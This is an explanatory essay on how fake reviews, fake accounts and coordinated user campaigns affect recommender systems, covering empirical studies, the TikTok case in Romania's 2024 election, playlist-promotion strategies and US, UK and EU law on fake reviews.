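Sellers buy fake reviews even where the law forbids it, and this gives researchers real cases to study. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, trained recommenders on real reviews with and without suspected spammers and compared the results. They used four data sets:

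| Data set | Users | Items | Ratings | Suspected spammers | Prediction shift, in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 5,857 | 14.9% | 0.087–0.159 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 66,060 | 20.3% | 0.119–0.160 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 252,056 | 3.6% | 0.110–0.130 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 428,781 | 4.1% | 0.100–0.105 |

Yelp filters out reviews it considers suspicious, so the researchers counted anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer. For Amazon, they counted a review as spam if it gave four or five stars and no more than 40% of readers' votes on it were "helpful".

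Shrestha and colleagues tested item-based filtering with 20 neighbours and four kinds of matrix factorization. The last column of the table gives the range across these recommenders. No average shift exceeded 0.160 stars, while the simulated attacks they cite produced shifts of 0.5 to 1.5. They doubt that such small changes are enough to promote or demote a product.

The recommendation lists also changed little. On the Amazon beauty data, removing the spammers lowered the hit ratio for the top five from 0.64% to 0.61% with one factorization method, but raised it very slightly with item-based filtering. On the Yelp data, the overall differences in hit ratio were not statistically significant.

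These averages combine users who were affected differently. On Amazon, removing the suspected spammers usually made predictions more accurate for people whose ratings differed most from the majority's, but often made them less accurate for mainstream users. The nonmainstream group made up 29% of genuine users in the beauty data and 25% in the health data. The suspected spammers mostly gave fours and fives, as everyone else did, so deleting their ratings probably removed some useful information as well.

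### Why real spam did less than simulated attacks

A simulated attacker designs each profile to influence the recommender, whereas a seller who pays for reviews may care only about the displayed average and the people who read the reviews. The average user in these data sets had rated fewer than two items, so most of the spam accounts probably lacked the filler ratings that make a fake profile influential.

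The comparison with simulations also mixes different algorithms. Lam and Riedl's largest shifts came from user-based filtering, which Shrestha and colleagues did not test. With item-based filtering, Shrestha and colleagues found shifts of 0.087 to 0.130, between the 0.069 and 0.471 from Lam and Riedl's two push attacks with 100 bots. However, suspected spammers were a much larger share of users than the bots were.

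Labelling errors make the result harder to interpret. A five-star review that readers found unhelpful may be honest but badly written. Fake reviews that got past Yelp's filter were labelled genuine, and these may have been the most skilful.

Shrestha and colleagues measured prediction shift by averaging the size of the changes and ignoring their direction, so rises and falls did not cancel out. Removing a fifth of a data set's users would produce some shift by this measure even if all those users were honest. Repeating each test with the same number of genuine users removed at random could have shown how much of the shift came from spam, but the study reports no such test.

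Ordinary review fraud therefore seems to have little effect on these recommenders on average. A few products may still have gained a lot, and the result may not apply to profiles designed to attack a recommender. The tests also used standard algorithms rather than the ones Yelp and Amazon run.

### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. VSquare, an investigative news outlet, reported that his support had risen from 5% to 23% in three weeks. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election in December, after the authorities released intelligence documents about a campaign for him on TikTok.

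The evidence that fake accounts supported Georgescu is strong. VSquare reports that the documents describe a campaign with more than 25,000 accounts. TikTok later reported that a network of 27,217 accounts had used a seller of fake engagement to post large numbers of comments promoting Georgescu and the political party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok dated this activity to December 2024, after Georgescu had won the first round on 24 November. December may be when TikTok found the network rather than when it began, but the report doesn't establish that these accounts helped him in that round.

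It is less clear who organised the campaign. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* describes an intelligence assessment that a highly skilled marketing firm was probably behind it. Another document suggested that a state might have directed the accounts. The documents only hint at Russian involvement, and Russia denies interfering.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. Under this law, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the investigation covers two areas:

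- TikTok's recommender systems, in particular the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service"
- TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content

In both areas, the Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt properly with the regional and linguistic features of national elections. It based its decision to open the case partly on the declassified documents, TikTok's own risk assessments and internal company records. These are suspicions, and the Commission said that opening the case did not prejudge the outcome.

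Even a decision against TikTok would not by itself prove that fake accounts changed the recommendations, because the legal question is whether the company took adequate precautions. TikTok could have broken the law by neglecting a risk that caused no harm, or obeyed it and still failed to stop every attack. Outsiders might learn more from the evidence behind a decision, since the Commission has ordered TikTok to preserve data and can ask for access to its algorithms.

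*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) summarises preliminary evidence for a plausible mechanism, in which coordinated accounts produced fake engagement that triggered TikTok's search recommendations and brought more people to content about the candidate. Ernst's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* reports that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also published a study of how the campaign manipulated TikTok's algorithm.

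Besides the fake accounts, the campaign involved undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of gifts during live broadcasts to amplify political content, according to *The Great Data Standoff*. Real people may have watched and shared the influencers' videos, which would raise the videos' ranking without any fake signal. Someone with TikTok's records could separate these effects by rerunning the ranking without the suspect accounts and counting how many recommendations disappear.

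TikTok denied giving Georgescu preferential treatment, according to eNCA's *EU steps up monitoring of TikTok ahead of Romania vote*. That denial could be true even if the manipulation worked, since a recommender that applies the same rules to every candidate will still promote the one with the most convincing fake support. The company also reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024 and more than 5,500 election-related items (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). Like its total for fake accounts, these figures don't measure how many people had already seen the material.

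The case was still open almost two years later. On 8 October 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and that the Commission was asking it for a large amount of evidence. He added that other European elections might supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The European Commission's *list designated vlops and vloses*, which records its enforcement actions against large platforms, shows no formal step against TikTok that month, although some coverage could give the impression that this was a new investigation. Hodea notes that the Commission has neither found TikTok guilty in this case nor decided on a fine.

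The slow progress does not appear to be due to open resistance from the company, which Regnier called "extremely cooperative" in February, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, called on the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

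On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings in a different case against TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing people more of what they have already watched, including videos about sadness or body image. Rabbit holes arise from users' own behaviour and don't require fake accounts, so the findings are not evidence about the Romanian election.

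Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu's rise in support coincided with the activity on TikTok, but real supporters, paid influencers and fake accounts were all active during the same weeks. Even with a complete record of the extra recommendations, estimating their effect on votes would require comparing people who saw those videos with similar voters who did not.

### Do people follow a manipulated prediction?

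The best evidence that a manipulated recommender affects its users comes from a much smaller setting. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens users to re-rate films. The site showed some films with a "prediction" equal to the user's earlier rating, some with one that was a star higher or lower, and some with none. Users' new ratings tended to move towards the prediction shown.

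This supports the third claim better than anything in the Romanian case. The researchers chose which predictions to alter and knew each person's earlier opinion of the film, so differences in taste can't easily explain the result. The effect also gives attackers a way to keep their influence after their accounts are removed.

Suppose a film has 20 honest ratings with an average of 3, and ten fake fives raise the average to 3.67. The next 70 viewers would otherwise also rate it 3 on average, but seeing the displayed average shifts their ratings 30% of the way towards it, to an average of 3.2. When the operator deletes the fakes, the film's average falls only to 3.16. The remaining increase, nearly a quarter of the original, comes entirely from real people's ratings.

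The 30% figure is invented, and the effect of a real attack may be much smaller. Cosley and colleagues altered predictions by a whole star, while the average shift in the Yelp and Amazon data was at most 0.160. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which may limit how much an attacker can alter them before users stop trusting the system.

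Changing a rating is also different from choosing a film, buying a product or voting. The people in this experiment had already rated the films, so it did not test whether a false prediction would have persuaded them to watch one. An operator that suspects an attack could measure this effect by ignoring the suspicious signals for a random half of its users and comparing what the two groups go on to choose. Knowingly leaving the other half exposed would be hard to justify during an election, but a shop or streaming service could run such a test for a few days.

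## When is coordinated influence an attack, and when is it legitimate?

An operator that discards suspicious signals may also discard those of real people who have agreed to act together. In the earlier matrix factorization example, five fake accounts raised an item's predicted rating by two thirds of a point. Five friends who sincerely loved the item would have raised it by the same amount, because the formula contains only ratings and vectors.

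Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users coordinate what they do on a platform to change what its software learns.

### Fans who place a song

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one song to playlists they already own. They took a public version of the model Deezer uses to suggest songs that continue a playlist, and trained it on playlists from a set of one million that US Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. The test did not affect any live service.

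The model recommends the songs that best fit what usually comes next. A song that ranks just below the cut-off isn't recommended, so scattered effort is mostly wasted. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways of concentrating that effort.

In the InClust strategy, the fans count the songs in their combined playlists and insert the new song directly before the most common one. They repeat this with the remaining playlists. The new song then becomes a candidate for recommendation when a listener's playlist resembles those that lead up to a hit.

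In the DirLoF strategy, each fan inserts the new song directly after the rarest song in the playlist. If that rare song appears in only two playlists, the fan supplies half the evidence about what follows it. Placing the new song after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists would have almost no effect. Fans have many rare songs to use, since nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once.

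DirLoF requires the fans to know which songs are rare across the service, but public information is a good substitute. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected the play counts Spotify displayed in 2024, years after people had made the playlists. With these counts, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with full information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

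They measured success by amplification, the share of test playlists that are recommended the song divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. The table converts their average results into shares of test playlists.

| Playlists the fans changed | Song placed at random | Song placed after the rarest track | Amplification with the rarest track |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0% | 0.46% | 23 |
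| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.34% | 1.6% | 16 |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 0.86% | 2.1% | 11 |

Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. The highest amplification was about 25, which gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appears equally often. It is unclear how small a group can achieve this, because the paper gives 60 playlists in one place and 0.025% of the data, or about 250, in another. InClust worked better for larger groups. With 2% of the playlists, or about 20,000, its amplification was about 10, so the song reached roughly 20% of test playlists.

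Whenever the new song gains a place, another song loses one. In the last row of the table, other songs lose about 215 places across 10,000 test playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the losses fell on songs of all levels of popularity and that no particular artist suffered much. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced one that suited the listener. The fans' own recommendations stayed about as accurate as before. The experiments covered one campaign at a time, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if thousands of fan groups did this at once.

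Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call a strategy authentic if it changes each playlist by no more than one song. This protects the fans' own listening, but the signal can still be insincere, because fans have to put the promoted song after the rarest track whether or not the two go well together. The definition also allows fake accounts. An attacker could copy 200 public playlists into fake accounts, insert a song by the same rule and give the model much the same evidence as 200 real fans.

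### Promoting an item for other people

People can also engage with content they don't want so that the recommender will show it to others who do. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses this as a game between a recommender and its users. Its motivating examples are TikTok campaigns in which users engaged with posts by Black creators and marginalised authors because they believed the platform was suppressing them.

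In their model, an item can disappear from recommendations without anyone deciding to suppress it. The recommender has limited data and computing power, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the user-item matrix. Suppose 100 people give a popular novel a rating of 1 and four other people give a niche novel a 1, with every other rating at 0. In this simple case, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, or √100 = 10 for the popular novel and √4 = 2 for the niche one. A recommender that drops every pattern weaker than 3 learns nothing about the niche novel and recommends the popular one to everybody, including the four people who don't want it.

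Now ten fans of the popular novel also rate the niche novel 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises from 2 to about 3.1, so the recommender keeps it, and the four people get the book they like. The ten helpers still get the popular novel because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche novel 1.2, the recommender would have sent it to them too.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign can improve some people's recommendations without making anyone else's worse. Their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the example above works without meeting all of them. The main proof assumes that:

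- the majority and the minority like entirely different items
- the people the campaign helps like only the promoted item
- all the helpers give that item the same rating, which is high enough to matter but lower than their rating for their own favourite
- each user receives one recommendation

Appendices relax some of these assumptions. The helpers also need to know roughly where the recommender's cut-off is and how strong the competing patterns are, which ordinary users would have trouble estimating.

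The campaign is a protest against the platform, but it can also benefit the platform. If the operator's goal is to show people what they like, the campaign really improves the service, raising the total value of the recommendations in the example from 100 to 104. If the goal is engagement, which the model measures as the sum of all ratings, the ten helpers add 10 × 0.8 = 8. This second gain follows from the definition of engagement, which counts any extra activity as a gain, including ratings from a thousand bots.

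Fedorova and colleagues then tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users' histories to pick two books out of four. The campaign consisted of 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each added one of ten little-known books to their shelf and interacted with one or more older books by the ten authors.

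The test included 149 cases in which a user had chosen the little-known book and the alternatives were by popular authors. The model recommended the book in 47 of these cases without the campaign and in 145 with the smallest version of the campaign. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

This is a large effect, but the campaign was enormous, and choosing from four books is much easier than choosing from a whole catalogue. The accuracy figure could also miss some harm, because the wrong options in that test were random books. The ten promoted books would seldom have been among them, so the model had few chances to recommend one to somebody who didn't want it.

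Some people already try to influence what others see. In a survey of 100 users of online platforms, Fedorova and colleagues found that 20 had interacted with something to get it recommended to other people, and 20 had avoided interacting with something so others would see it less. In total, 32 had done at least one. Most of those who promoted something wanted to help a source they liked or supported, while common reasons for avoidance were politics and harmful content. The sample was small, and because the questions were about individual behaviour, the survey doesn't measure how many people join organised campaigns.

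### Testing five kinds of campaign

Six features might separate legitimate coordination from an attack: whether the participants are real people, whether their signals are sincere, whether they disclose the campaign, whether anyone pays them, whom it harms, and whether it breaks the platform's rules. The table applies the first five to invented but typical cases.

| Campaign | Real people? | Sincere? | Disclosed? | Unpaid? | Main harm |
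|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans add a song to their playlists | Yes | They like the song but choose its position tactically | Not to other listeners | Yes | Many artists each lose a little |
| People angry at a publisher's politics give its novels one star | Yes | The anger is sincere but isn't about the novels | Often, in a public appeal | Yes | Authors lose sales, and readers see misleading ratings |
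| A shop gives customers a discount for five-star reviews | Yes | Only if they would have given five stars anyway | Seldom | No | Shoppers and honest competitors |
| A critic's opponents report her posts as abuse, knowing that they break no rule | Yes | No | Seldom | Usually | The critic loses her audience |
| A group tells its members to vote down a Community Note | Yes | Only if they read the note and judge it unhelpful | Sometimes | Usually | Readers may lose accurate information |

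All five campaigns pass the identity test, so a phone check would stop none of them. It is still useful against one person who runs many accounts.

The other tests often give conflicting results. Judging by payment would condemn a customer who accepts a discount and writes an honest review, but not the volunteers who make false reports about the critic. Disclosure helps an operator or a journalist give a campaign less weight, but a listener who hears a recommended song still can't tell that fans arranged it. Platform rules determine what an operator may punish, but they may be unfair. An operator could forbid the fans' campaign while selling the same exposure to a record company. Operators sometimes defend the feature that a campaign exploits, as Twitter did in the dispute over CVE-2023-29218.

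Sincerity is easier to judge by asking what people claim when they send each signal. Someone who reports a post as abuse claims that it breaks a rule. Someone who gives a star rating claims to be giving their opinion of the product, and someone who votes on a Community Note claims to be judging that note. Adding a song to a playlist involves very little claim, since people do it for all sorts of reasons. On this view, the false reports are the clearest attack, because the participants make a claim they know to be false and one person bears nearly all the harm. The fan campaign is the easiest to defend. The boycott falls in between, and a shop could reasonably display the protest ratings but leave them out of its recommender.

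The best argument for coordination is that recommendations are already very unequal and users have few other ways to change them. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's data, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations before any campaign. A recommender that learns mainly from popular tastes can also serve a minority badly, as in the example with two novels. In that case, a campaign gives the recommender information it would otherwise discard.

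The best argument against coordination is that it rewards organisation rather than merit or need. Small groups got the highest amplification in the playlist experiment, but large groups got far more exposure. With about 200 playlists, the song reached 0.46% of test playlists, while with 20,000 it reached about 20%. A star with a large fan club could therefore outdo the unknown artists the method was meant to help. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge this risk and warn that one person who controls many playlists could use the method for private gain. If the practice became common, playlists would also become poorer evidence of which songs people like to hear together.

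Coordination is therefore easiest to justify when it corrects a gap that outsiders can measure and no one loses much as a result. It is harder to justify when the organisers already have a large audience, or when they aim to hide one person or work.

### What US law prohibits

The law mostly avoids these questions by concentrating on sellers. The main US rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, took full effect on 21 October 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. A star rating with no text counts as a review.

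The rule also prohibits a business from offering rewards for reviews on the condition that they express a positive or negative sentiment. It has no exception for honest or disclosed reviews, so the shop in the table breaks the rule even if every customer loves the product. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If the court counted each review as a violation, the roughly 300 fake reviews in the larger RAGAN attack could cost a seller up to $15.9 million.

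A "business" in this rule is someone who sells products or services, so the prohibition on fake reviews doesn't cover fans or boycotters who sell nothing. The FTC adds in its guidance that people who make or sell fake reviews as a business can be liable, as can advertising agencies and review brokers.

Another provision prohibits anyone from buying or selling followers, views, plays or likes that they knew or should have known were fake, if these misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. This could cover bots that inflate a song's public play count. But the definition includes only measures that the public uses to judge influence, so it doesn't seem to cover hidden clicks that only a recommender uses. The wire fraud case over streaming royalties suggests that other laws might still apply to those clicks. The provision may also not cover followers bought for a political campaign,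 because the purpose isn't commercial.

According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case by late December 2025. It accused the company Growth Cave of using testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. The FTC also sent ten warning letters that December. Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* identifies the recipients as three injury law firms, an accountant and six property managers.

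The 2026 cases involved more elaborate deception:

- In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and rewarding customers for five stars. The company also allegedly bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, according to Truth in Advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* adds that bots used fake profiles to comment on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC later finalised a settlement.
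- In May, the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair firms and filled their listings with fake five-star reviews, as Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports.
- In October, a court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accused of deceptive review practices as well as false promises to victims of sextortion, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026).

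Under the rule, the government has to prove that the reviews or profiles were deceptive, but not that they changed anyone's recommendations. This makes enforcement much easier, because outsiders can rarely measure those changes.

The FTC has been less strict with companies that make writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a feature that generates reviews. LexBlog reports that the FTC later set the order aside because it concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A seller who posts fake reviews written with such a tool is still liable.

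### What UK and EU law prohibit

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited fake reviews since April 2025. Schedule 20 defines a fake review as one that claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. It also prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning reviews that hide a reward. Disclosure therefore matters more than it does under the US rule against paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment.

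The Act also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and misleading information derived from reviews. That wording could plausibly cover a ranking based on fake ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In 2025 it obtained commitments from Google and Amazon to do more against fake reviews, in investigations it had opened under the previous law. Amazon's commitments also cover sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product.

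EU consumer law likewise prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews and endorsements to promote products. The Digital Services Act regulates the platforms instead. The Commission's open case against TikTok over Romania's election concerns duties under Article 34, which expressly covers fake or automated use of a service, and Article 35, which lists changes to recommenders among the possible remedies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the same Act, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without X properly checking who was behind the account.

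None of these laws deals directly with real people who coordinate without pay. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act comes closest, since it requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Because the rule applies only to people who do this frequently, it would not stop a thousand people from each sending one false report about a critic.
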